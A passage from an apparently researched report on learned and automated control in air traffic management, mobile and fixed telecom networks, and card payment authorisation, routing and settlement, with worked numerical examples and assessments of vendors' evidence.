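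The twin contains a learned model of how aircraft fly. The standard model calculates climbs and descents from equations and reference values for each aircraft type. Pepper and colleagues kept the energy equations but replaced the values for thrust, drag and airspeed with ones fitted to past flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of July 2019, this reduced the average error in airspeed from 23 knots to 17, and in rate of descent from 1,009 feet a minute to 566. Even so, an error of 566 feet a minute would, over a full minute, use up more than half of the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation. The twin therefore generates a range of plausible paths, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising one.

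Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on an adapted version of the first exam that NATS trainees take, after a five-month course. Each agent controlled traffic in a fictional sector in three half-hour exercises it had not seen. Instructors graded its work, and a separate assessor decided whether it was satisfactory in four areas. The exam left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

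| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent uses machine learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The developers improved Hawk between the two published rounds of exams by revising those rules. Falcon uses an evolutionary search to optimise each aircraft's path. The project has also built reinforcement-learning agents, but those two rounds did not include them.

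Hawk failed on safety in August although no aircraft came too close. A test that counted only actual losses of separation would have given it full marks, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Ensuring separation means making certain that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. For example, an agent may let one aircraft climb through another's height because it predicts a gap of 7 miles. If a pilot turns late, the gap may shrink to 4. A trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed each other.

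The instructors' judgements were reasonably consistent. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 exercises, some performed by humans and others by machines. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was no worse for machines than for people. The exams were short, with only 90 minutes of traffic per agent in each round.

Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are already nearing human performance in routine scenarios. This is optimistic, because the agents have not yet passed the first exam, although Hawk came close. The researchers treat live deployment as outside the scope of their work. A companion paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital* (2026), lists shadowing of live traffic as a planned capability, in which an agent could decide how to handle real flights without sending them instructions.

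According to Carvell and colleagues, Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype has come closest to automating these decisions, but it was not in operation when they wrote, and it relies on hand-made methods instead of machine learning. A more limited British trial may influence real flights sooner. The University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026) announces a two-winter trial of AI-driven changes to flight paths in the eastern North Atlantic, intended to avoid the condensation trails that contribute to warming.

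### ACAS X, computed in advance

If a controller's instructions fail to keep two aircraft apart, an onboard collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA sponsored ACAS X as a successor to the current system, TCAS II. Its designers began with a model of how two aircraft might move, including the probability that a pilot responds late or the other aircraft turns. They also assigned a penalty to each outcome, very high for a collision and much lower for an unnecessary alert. ACAS X is not machine learning, though it is easily mistaken for it.

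A computer then worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each combination of height difference, climb rates and time remaining, it calculated the expected cost of every possible action, assuming the best decisions afterwards. This method is called dynamic programming. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10:

| Situation | Action now | Collision risk | Chance of an alert, now or later | Expected cost |
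|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds left | Wait | 0.02% | 30% | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 30 seconds left | Alert | 0.01% | 100% | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 20 seconds left | Wait | 0.30% | 90% | 30 + 9 = 39 |
| 20 seconds left | Alert | 0.05% | 100% | 5 + 10 = 15 |

With 30 seconds left, waiting carries a lower penalty than alerting because the aircraft will probably pass safely anyway, but with 20 seconds left the system should alert. The real calculation produces a very large table of such penalties. In flight, the software estimates the current situation, looks up the penalties and picks the action with the lowest one.

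Data influenced the design, since engineers adjusted the costs after simulating encounters modelled on radar recordings. But the table is the solution to a stated optimisation problem, and it does not change in service, however many encounters an aircraft has. To change it, the developers have to produce a new version and get it approved.

Pilots must immediately follow the collision-avoidance system's advisories to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless following them would endanger the aircraft. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite its system's advisory to climb. The other crew was descending in line with its own system's advisory. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry out the manoeuvre itself, based on a fixed table, while the pilots supervise.

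Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, reducing about two gigabytes of data to a few megabytes. Such a network would be a learned model, and it could recommend a different action from the table in some situations. Its developers would have to show that none of those differences is dangerous.

### Rules for learned systems

ACAS X is built on the principle that engineers should finish and test the logic before anyone flies with it. Regulators accept this principle and have so far applied it to machine learning too. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, divides AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists people, level 2 AI works in a team with them, and level 3 AI acts with much more autonomy. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, and only models that finish learning before they enter service. In November 2025 the agency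 proposed formal specifications with the same limits.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety draws a similar line between "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. It proposes starting with fixed models in uses where a failure would do little harm, and extending approval as experience grows. The roadmap sets no binding requirements, and existing rules for aircraft software still apply. Those rules are hard for a neural network to meet because they call for developers to trace each piece of code to a stated requirement, and no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement.

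These positions mainly concern aircraft and their equipment, and ground systems have even less specific guidance. Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published standards for machine learning in air traffic management, and they say it is unclear whether a regulator should assess an agent and its digital twin separately or together. For SMART, the FAA is both the customer and the safety authority, although a separate office within the agency oversees its air traffic services. No outside regulator has to approve the system, so the lawmakers' unanswered questions matter more.

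A fixed model can become less accurate as traffic changes, as AEMO's neural network did when electricity demand changed. In April 2020 the pandemic cut European flights by almost 90%, and a model trained on 2019 data would have kept predicting the short cuts and delays of normal traffic. A supervisor would have noticed that at once, but a gradual change, such as an airline adopting a slower descent, is easier to miss. Every retrained version also has to go through the safety tests again.

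## Mobile and fixed telecom networks

Mobile networks have changed their own settings without human approval since the early years of 4G, whereas air traffic controllers decide on every instruction to an aircraft. A bad change usually causes a slow download or a dropped call, and the software can often reverse it. Most of this automation began as fixed rules. Operators have since added learned models, and in 2025 Deutsche Telekom began using a language-model agent that can change its live network. The industry's scale of autonomy measures how much work software takes over from people, whether it uses fixed rules or learned models, so it is often hard to tell how much of an "autonomous" network is learned.

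### How cells adjust themselves

A mobile network consists of cells, each an area served by its own set of antennas. In a self-organising network, automatic functions tune the cells. The 2017 survey *From 4G to 5G* traces these functions through successive versions of the 4G standard.

One function maintains each cell's neighbour list, which contains the nearby cells to which it can hand over a phone. When a phone reports a strong cell that is missing from the list, the base station adds it. A second function adjusts handover thresholds, which determine how much stronger a neighbour's signal must be before a phone moves. Load balancing shifts phones from busy cells to quieter ones. Cell sleep saves electricity by turning off cells that only add capacity while a larger cell covers the same area. 3GPP's *TS 28.310* (2025), the energy-saving specification from the main mobile standards body,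 calls these added-capacity cells "capacity booster" cells.

Suppose cells A and B have equal capacity, with A at 90% load and B at 50%. A phone moves from A to B when B's signal is at least 3 decibels stronger, or about twice the power, and moves back when A's is at least 3 decibels stronger. Every five minutes, load-balancing software checks whether A is above 80% load. If so, it lowers the margin for moving to B by 1 decibel and raises the margin for moving back by 1 decibel. Suppose each step moves 5 percentage points of load from A to B.

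| Minute | Margin A to B (dB) | Margin B to A (dB) | Load on A | Load on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 85% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 60% |

The function has to change both margins. If it lowered only the first to −4 and left the second at 3, a phone that received A 3.5 decibels more strongly than B would meet both conditions and switch back and forth between the cells, which engineers call ping-pong.

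Even when load balancing works properly, it can conflict with the function that adjusts handover thresholds. After load balancing lowers the margin to 1 decibel, phones move to B when its signal is barely stronger, so more handovers fail. The threshold function then raises the margin to 2 decibels, which brings A's load back to 85%, and load balancing lowers the margin again. *Modeling, implementation and performance analysis of mobility load balancing* (2016) notes that the two functions can have conflicting objectives.

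A coordinator prevents this by checking each function's request before it takes effect. It might block further changes to a margin for 30 minutes after each adjustment and give the threshold function priority whenever failed handovers exceed a limit. Load balancing would then have to use a third cell or leave cell A at 85%.

Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, propose a more mathematical coordinator. If two functions each respond to a change in the other's setting with a change twice as large, a change of 1 leads to changes of 2, then 4, then 8. Their coordinator changes each setting by a weighted combination of all the functions' requests, with weights that make such disturbances die out. They demonstrated it on a 4G example with three functions.

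None of this requires machine learning. A learned version of load balancing might predict that A will reach 90% at 17:30 and start moving phones at 17:00, or estimate how much load each decibel moves at a given cell. Researchers have worked on this for over a decade. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Mobility Load Balancing SON in LTE Networks* (2014) cites earlier load balancing based on a form of reinforcement learning. Engineers call functions "off-line" if they run in the central management system instead of the base stations, according to the same paper. These functions still change the live network, so they don't count as offline analysis on the five-level scale.

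### Radio intelligent controllers

The company that supplies a base station has traditionally also supplied its tuning functions. Open radio networks let operators install other companies' applications on a separate platform, the radio intelligent controller. *Scalable machine learning-based approaches for energy saving in densely deployed Open RAN* (2026) describes the controller's two layers, which work above the base station's own, faster control.

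| Layer | Loop time | Applications | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base station | Under 10 milliseconds | Built in | Choose which phone transmits next |
| Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | Steer phones between cells |
| Non-real-time controller | Over 1 second | rApps | Set policies and long-term goals |

An xApp makes decisions too quickly for people to approve each one, but they can limit its decisions in advance through the policies that rApps pass down. For example, a policy can forbid an xApp to put certain cells to sleep during a football match. A learned xApp working within such limits is in a bounded closed loop, provided a conventional function takes over when the xApp fails.

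Energy is an obvious target because base stations use 73–77% of a mobile network's electricity, according to the same paper. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) tested an xApp on an emulated network for a dense city, not a live one. The xApp, which combined rules with a learned model, cut power use by 13.27% from the study's baseline. It saved more than a simple rule that put small cells to sleep only when no phone was using them. Savings from different applications are hard to compare, and *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) argues that the industry needs widely accepted procedures for testing how much an xApp or rApp saves.

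### Results from live networks

One of the best-documented live systems is in Denmark, where software from the equipment maker Ericsson has managed cell energy use on TDC NET's mobile network since May 2024. The operator sets the goal, and the software adapts energy saving to the traffic at each site. Ericsson (2025) reports that the software cut energy use per gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network it covered, saving around 800 megawatt-hours in 2024.

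Energy per gigabyte can overstate savings when traffic grows, because much of a base station's consumption doesn't depend on traffic. If traffic grew by 10% and electricity use stayed the same, energy per gigabyte would fall by 9%. Ericsson does not explain how it allowed for traffic growth, so the evidence for the saving is grade 1.

Other figures come from short trials or lack a comparison. According to TelecomTV's *Ericsson and Ooredoo Qatar complete Automated Energy Saver proof of concept*, a different Ericsson feature cut radio power by about 15% in a one-week test. In Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said that its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern to keep customers connected. The figure does not show how many of these adjustments depended on a learned model,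 since a fixed rule could also redirect antennas towards an area where a neighbouring site had lost power.

### What "level 4" covers

Operators usually describe their progress on a 0-to-5 scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides a task into five activities and assigns each to people, the system or both.

| Level | Carry out | Monitor | Analyse | Decide | Set the goal |
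|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Only level 5 applies to everything an operator does. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that level 4 covers "select scenarios", a qualification that rarely appears in press releases. A scenario is one type of work on one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio network. An operator can therefore announce level 4 for one scenario while doing most of its other work at level 2.

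Even within a scenario, level 4 leaves some decisions to people. TM Forum's target for fault management includes human review of high-risk commands and certain repairs. TM Forum expects software to handle more than 60% of routine radio network tuning jobs from start to finish.

Operators first score themselves using TM Forum's questionnaire. Since June 2025 they have also been able to ask TM Forum to validate the result. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes this service as independent, but its independence is limited because the association's members include the companies it assesses. Consultants can also have an interest in the result. GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) says that Vodafone's score of 3.4 for handling faults and incidents came from a programme with Capgemini, which also helped design Vodafone's plan for reaching level 4.

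By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. In its survey, 21% of respondents rated their company at level 3 or above overall, while an Accenture study found 79% of operators still at level 0 or 1. Fierce Network reported both percentages, as well as TM Forum's finding that its own assessment tool is too subjective.

Scores also vary widely between tasks. The consultancy Bain analysed mostly self-assessed results from 45 operators and found an average of 3.9 for saving energy, 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for changing equipment or configurations. Operators choose which scenarios to assess, so these averages probably overstate the industry's level. Bain places most operators at level 1 or 2 across all their work.

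An operator can claim a high TM Forum level for a tool that does not control a live network. Telefónica's Brazilian company, Vivo, claimed level 4 for planning its transmission network and reported benefits including a 60% cut in the time to approve budgets, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. On the five-level scale for infrastructure, a planning tool like this is offline or advisory. A simple rule that puts a cell to sleep would score lower on TM Forum's scale, even though it acts on the network without approval.

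### One claim in detail

In June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, announced the country's first validated level 4 autonomy. Its system deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals so that they interfere with distant cells. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, describes it in enough detail to answer most of the six questions about vendors' claims.

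| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is learned? | Prediction of falling service quality; an AI agent also turns goals into tasks |
| What acts on the output? | The system itself, in the "standard operational flow" |
| Since when? | No start date; validated by June 2026 |
| On what share of the network? | One service, on the fixed wireless network that covers 800,000 premises |
| Against which baseline? | None given |
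| What happens when it is off? | Fallback and rollback are automatic, but Ericsson does not describe the fallback |

This is probably a bounded closed loop, since the system acts alone but can reverse its changes. Ericsson doesn't publish the limits on those changes, or how often events fall outside the standard flow and need a person. The evidence is grade 2, because NBN Co's chief technology officer confirms the use. TM Forum also independently validated which activities the software performs. However, the announcement gives no measurements of service quality before and after, so the only evidence of a benefit to customers is the companies' own statements.

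Rollback protects a network only if the software detects that a change has made things worse. If a cell handles 1,000 connections an hour and drops five of them before a harmful change and seven after it, the difference over one hour could easily be chance. It would take roughly 12 hours of data from before the change and 12 from after to show with reasonable confidence that the change did harm. The software can detect a severe fault in minutes, but small faults may last much longer, and a faulty model could introduce the same one at thousands of cells. Pooling the results from those cells would reveal the fault much sooner.

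### Agents that draft and agents that act

Language-model agents can diagnose faults that fixed rules don't cover, because they can read logs, manuals and engineers' notes. The industry usually calls a system a copilot if it only helps a person and an agent if it can also act, but many systems called agents only draft a diagnosis or a configuration for an engineer to approve.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which uses Google's Gemini models, makes changes to the network as well as recommending them. Geelen, writing for the company, describes three agents. The first searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events such as concerts and estimates their size. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd and recommends changes. The third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

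The RAN Guardian agent went live in Germany in November 2025. According to Deutsche Telekom (2026), it triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month without human involvement, or only three or four a day. The company also reports that the agent identified 237,000 events for 2026, but this figure does not measure how often it changed the network. Accounts of the time saved differ. Geelen gives a reduction from roughly an hour to a few minutes, while the later account gives one from hours to about a minute. Neither account includes the number of changes that helped or the number that staff reversed.

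Deutsche Telekom has since set out to use agents across its whole network, but humans still approve critical changes, Tomás reported in October in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (2026). RAN Guardian is therefore best classed as a bounded closed loop for routine changes, with grade 2 evidence. Its successor, MINDR, extends the approach from the radio network to the rest of the system. By early 2026 the company had tested MINDR and planned to deploy it later that year, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026).

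China Mobile reports automation on a much larger scale. It has just over a billion mobile subscribers. In 2023, its Guangdong subsidiary handled 30,000 fault reports a month on the links between base stations and the core network alone. Each took an average of 45 minutes of expert time, or about 22,500 hours a month in total. With its supplier Huawei, the company introduced copilots and agents based on a language model with more than 10 billion weights, alongside smaller specialised models. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* reports a saving equivalent to 5,500 full-time staff, about a tenth of the workforce in the areas concerned.

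The same account describes a "dark" operations centre as eliminating the need for human oversight of critical functions. But in the first deployment of the radio-fault system, in Hangzhou, more than 100 engineers used it every day and closed over 8,000 fault reports a month, or about 80 per engineer, so people were still doing much of the work. STL Partners' *China Mobile* reports that Huawei's system for internet-protocol networks fixed all software faults through closed-loop automation. This suggests that some repairs happen without approval, but the report doesn't show whether a language model chooses the repair or only identifies the fault and triggers a prewritten script.

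| System | May it change the live network? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAN Guardian, Deutsche Telekom | Yes, except critical changes | Live since November 2025 |
| MINDR, Deutsche Telekom | Designed for "controlled remediation" | Tested; deployment planned for 2026 |
| Fault agents, China Mobile | Apparently, for some faults | Live |
| Copilots, China Mobile | No, they guide engineers | Live |
| Service-design agents, Telefónica Deutschland | No live use reported | Trial completed in 2026 |

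Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* describes a test of whether AI agents can design network slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment but each have guaranteed properties.

AI agents with permission to act still seem to be rare. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reported in November that operators were deploying agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, but that letting agents carry out actions without people remained a longer-term ambition. *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (Lam, 2026) found that many operators had trials that work in controlled conditions but can't move to live networks. According to Telecoms Tech News, a research firm that tracks 50 operators found none that had removed human reviewers from exception handling.

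RAN Guardian also takes some of its input from the public, which is an unusual weakness for a control system. A convincing false announcement of a concert might lead it to prepare for a crowd that never arrives. The likely harm is small, because the agent checks its information automatically and real-time measurements would show little traffic at the antennas. The harm would be greater if a similar agent could switch off equipment based on what it read.

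### Routing by protocol

Fixed networks have redirected traffic automatically for decades without learned models. In a protocol such as OSPF, each router sends the others a list of its working links with a metric for each, and every router uses the same map to calculate the paths with the lowest total metric. If the direct link between two cities has a metric of 10 and a detour has a total of 7 + 8 = 15, traffic takes the direct link. When that link fails, the routers notify each other, recalculate and switch to the detour, typically within seconds. Between different companies' networks, routers use a protocol called BGP to exchange lists of reachable addresses, and they choose among the available routes by preferences that engineers have set.

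This rerouting is fully automatic classical control, since nobody approves the new paths. It can also spread mistakes, because routers act on information from one another and one wrong setting can affect a whole network, as in Canada's 2022 Rogers outage. Automatic rollback may then fail if the commands to restore the old setting have to travel over the failed network.

Learned models can work alongside these protocols by forecasting traffic, diagnosing faults or proposing new settings. The test laboratory EANTC found that automated set-up of some internet-protocol services was already practical. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* described automated optimisation as still experimental in most parts of the network, because mistakes could do harm and AI's behaviour is hard to predict in situations its training did not cover.

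## Card payments and transaction routing

Software makes almost all decisions to approve or decline card payments. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) report in *TREASURE* that Visa processes over 300 billion transactions a year, or about 9,500 a second, and uses more than 100 machine-learning models. People could not review that many payments one by one. A wrongly declined payment is harder to fix than a bad telecom setting, which an operator can reverse within minutes. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the shopper has usually paid another way or left.

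### From the terminal to the bank and back

When a shopper taps a card, the terminal sends a request to the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank or payment company. The acquirer passes it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same path. According to Visa (2026), issuers answer "within seconds".

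| Stage | What happens | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant and acquirer | Choose a route and send the request | Sometimes |
| Network | Calculates a fraud score and forwards the request | Yes, in the score |
| Issuer | Checks the card, the balance and its fraud rules, then answers | Often in part |
| Clearing and settlement | Banks exchange final details and pay each other | No |

Fraud models have only a fraction of this time to run. Mastercard gives a response time of 125 milliseconds for its current score, Decision Intelligence Pro. Visa has a separate score for attacks in which criminals use software to test large numbers of stolen or guessed card details. That score takes 20 milliseconds, according to Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article that Visa paid for.

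Visa's main score, Advanced Authorization, uses more than 500 risk attributes. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* lists some, including the amount, the time of day, whether the purchase is online, and whether the customer has used the account at that store before.

### How rules turn a score into an answer

The score alone does not stop a payment. Visa offers issuers a second product, Risk Manager, where they set their own strategies for acting on the score. Issuers can add Mastercard's score to their existing fraud checks or let Mastercard's tool apply alert and decline thresholds, according to Fuels Market News' *Mastercard Rolls Out Artificial Intelligence Across Its Global Network*.

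For example, an issuer might approve online payments with a fraud score below 70 out of 100, ask for a one-time code if the score is between 70 and 90, and decline the rest. Other rules override the score. The issuer will decline a payment from a stolen card or an empty account even if the score is zero. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), issuers in several regions must decline a payment if the chip fails and the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead.

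Network rules also make it hard to involve a person in the decision. Issuers could once answer a payment request with a referral, which told the merchant to contact the bank. Visa (2024) prohibits referrals, and if an issuer sends one anyway, Visa's network approves or declines the payment using the issuer's preset backup rules. Staff still write the fraud rules, investigate alerts and take calls from customers, but they do not approve ordinary payments, so the score feeds into the issuer's rules automatically.

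### Why most flagged payments are genuine

Suppose 1,000,000 payments include 1,000 frauds, and a model catches 70% of the frauds but wrongly flags 0.5% of good payments. If the issuer declines everything the model flags, it stops 700 frauds and 4,995 good payments. Only about 12% of the flags are right, because good payments outnumber frauds by 999 to one. The model can still be useful, because a flagged payment is over 120 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average one.

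The issuer can change the balance by raising or lowering the threshold, the score above which it acts. The middle row of the table below repeats the earlier example, and the other two rows show how the same model might perform at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Good payments stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| Middle | 700 | 4,995 | 12% |
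| Low | 850 | 19,980 | 4% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 200 more frauds but also declines 3,996 more good payments, or about 20 per fraud. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one declines about 100 more good payments for each extra fraud stopped. An issuer that loses $100 on each missed fraud and $3 on each wrongful decline should therefore choose the middle threshold. The merchant may prefer a different one, because it loses the sale when the issuer declines a good payment.

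Extra verification reduces the number of genuine payments lost to wrong flags. If the issuer asks for a one-time code instead of declining a flagged payment, and 90% of genuine customers enter it, the issuer loses about 500 genuine payments instead of 4,995. However, some fraudsters will get through by tricking customers into revealing the code.

### A live test at Ant International

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from Ant International, a large Asian payments company. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's new fraud model, which has about 7 billion weights. The model combines the payment history of the user, card and device with details of the current payment and a map of connections between users. Ant calculates the information from the map in advance.

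When a payment arrives, the software takes 50–60 milliseconds to retrieve the history, and the model takes 47 milliseconds on average to return a score. A separate program then combines the score with the active rules and makes the decision. It may intervene in only 0.5% of payments. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds.

From June to October 2026, Ant ran a test on 30% of its platform's transactions, assigning them at random to the new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models scored card payments but the scores didn't affect decisions. This made the comparison more reliable, because a company that declines a payment usually can't find out whether it was fraudulent. Ant later checked how much of the confirmed fraud was among each model's highest-scoring 0.5% of payments. In the second stage, the scores determined the decisions.

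| Model | Share of fraud in the top 0.5% | Chargeback rate in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Older decision-tree model | 7.39% | Baseline |
| Older neural network | 16.52% | 12.66% lower |
| New model | 29.79% | 28.28% lower |

The chargeback rate is the value of payments reversed after a dispute, as a share of all successful payments. Adjusting for differences in payment dates reduces the new model's improvement to 26.09%. The paper's headline figure is a 37.88% cut in the overall loss rate, which covers all the payment businesses in the test and accounts for money recovered in disputes.

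Even the new model missed about 70% of the fraud at this limit. If fraud were as common as in the earlier example, the model would stop about 298 frauds and 4,702 good payments per million payments, so only 6% of the payments it stopped would be fraudulent. The older decision-tree model would stop 74 frauds if it stopped the same number of payments.

This is grade 3 evidence. Ant states what the model does, how its scores affect payments and when it ran, but the company's own staff measured the results. Chargebacks can take months to arrive, and Ant counted only those it had received by 25 October, 11 days after the test ended. The delay affected all three models, so later chargebacks probably won't change their ranking, but they could change the size of the improvement.

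The new model caught 83.22% of fraud in IBM's synthetic card payment dataset at the same 0.5% limit, almost three times the share it caught in the live test. Leak detectors showed a similar gap between easy and harder tests.

Fraudsters also respond to the model. Han and colleagues describe a payer who changed cards after a rejection but kept the same device, then changed both after a second rejection. The third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. A fraud model can go out of date faster than a model of electricity demand because each decline helps fraudsters learn how to avoid the next one.

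### Claims by Visa and Mastercard

Yeh and colleagues at Visa used about six billion past transactions from 30 million cardholders to train and test a new model, with the last month reserved for testing. The model was 111% better than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour, on a measure that Visa keeps secret. The paper's main idea is to train one model for many tasks, but a version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour was 96% better than the deployed system, so most of the gain did not depend on that idea. In November 2025 Visa was still working towards full deployment, which would follow further stages including parallel running and regulatory review.

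Mastercard's score draws on more than 143 billion transactions a year, according to its *Transaction Fraud Decisioning for Issuers* (2025). When the company launched the Pro version in February 2024, it claimed that fraud detection improved by 20% on average and by as much as 300% in some cases. The announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*, attributes both figures to "initial modeling". These figures are grade 1 evidence and do not come from live use.

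Visa's *Intelligent transaction security* advertises that an issuer in Latin America cut its false declines by 90% after "optimising" with Advanced Authorization. This is also grade 1 evidence, and the figure means little without the amount of fraud before and after. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from middle to high cuts false declines by 80% without changing the model, but lets through 200 more frauds.

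Surveys do not show how many issuers use such models. PYMNTS's *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (2026) reports that 89% of issuers plan to "adopt or expand" AI against fraud, but this figure combines issuers that already use it with those that only plan to.

### Learned routing and retries

A large merchant can often send a payment through any of several gateways, the services that connect it to banks and card networks. Each gateway's success rate varies with the customer's bank, the type of card and technical faults. Many merchants choose a gateway by fixed rules, such as trying the cheapest first, but a machine-learning model can estimate which one is most likely to succeed.

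Razorpay, an Indian payment company, has used an AI system to route millions of transactions. *An AI-powered Smart Routing Solution for Payment Systems* (Bygari, 2021) describes two steps. First, fixed rules and a simple learned model that predicts gateway failures narrow down the options. Then a second model, built from many decision trees, estimates each remaining option's chance of success from recent results, giving less weight to older ones. The paper reports a 4–6% improvement in the success rate across all payment methods. No one approves the route, but the fixed rules limit the model's choice, so this is close to a bounded closed loop.

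A model that always picks the gateway with the highest recorded success rate gets no new data on the others. If gateway A succeeds 90% of the time and B 85%, software that sends every payment to A will not detect it if B improves to 95%. Bandit methods solve this by continuing to try the alternatives. A simple version sends 50 of every 1,000 payments to B. At the original success rates, about 2.5 more payments per 1,000 fail than if all went to A.

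Bandit software also has to discard old results. Suppose A develops a fault and its success rate drops to 50%. If the software averages A's last 10,000 payments, A's average stays above B's until about 1,250 more payments have gone through A. If it averages only the last 200, it switches to B after about 25. But the shorter average varies by a couple of percentage points through chance, so the software will sometimes switch away from A when A has no fault.

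Chaudhary, Rai and Gupta (2023), in *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits*, tested this approach on live payments at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. Their system can handle more than 10,000 transactions a second and raised the success rate by 0.92% compared with fixed rules. Han and colleagues report a 2.16% improvement over Ant's existing routing model but do not say whether they measured it on live payments. These figures all come from people connected with the companies or their systems, and the baselines differ, so they cannot be used to tell which method is best.

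Software can also choose when to retry a declined payment. If an account was short of money on the 28th, for example, a model might schedule the retry for the customer's usual payday. Network rules limit this too. Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees* lists response codes for payments that the issuer will never approve, such as those from closed accounts or stolen cards. Merchants may not retry these, even if a model predicts that a retry would succeed.

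### Clearing, settlement and instant payments

When an issuer approves a payment, no money has yet moved between the banks. The acquirer later sends the final details to the issuer through the network (clearing), and the banks pay each other (settlement). If Bank A's customers spent $5.0 million at Bank B's merchants, and Bank B's customers spent $4.2 million at Bank A's merchants, Bank A can settle both totals by paying Bank B $0.8 million, before fees.

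Fixed rules govern both steps. Under Mastercard's rules, an acquirer normally has seven days to submit a payment for clearing after a final approval, and 30 days after a preauthorisation, such as a hotel deposit. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated to Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* sets limits of five or ten days for many payments. Both banks must arrive at exactly the same amount, so there is no reason to have a model estimate it. A learned model can help a bank forecast how much cash it will need, though the forecast does not change what the bank owes. Visa has worked on a forecasting product called Smarter Settlement Forecast.

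Instant-payment systems such as India's UPI move money between bank accounts within seconds. This leaves little time to catch a mistake after approval, so banks need to check for fraud before the money leaves. Razorpay's learned routing covers UPI as well as cards, but it does not decide whether a payment is fraudulent. FedNow, the US central bank's instant system, gives banks some controls based on fixed rules, such as limits on payment size and lists of blocked accounts.

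A central operator could spot patterns that no single bank can see, such as one account receiving money from victims at five banks, but it may know less than the customer's own bank about the customer's device and habits. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements tested machine learning for this kind of central detection in Project Hertha, but they used simulated transactions.

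### When the issuer does not answer

If an issuer is offline or answers too late, the network can decide on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* describes the practice as being as old as Visa's network. Mastercard requires issuers to use it and makes them liable for every payment it approves. A slow fraud model at the issuer can therefore send payments to stand-in processing, just as an outage would.

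Traditional stand-in uses fixed limits that each issuer sets in advance. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, issuers set these limits so cautiously that stand-in approved only 67% of payments, while issuers approved 93% when they were available. The same rules also applied to all accounts in a given range of card numbers, whatever their history.

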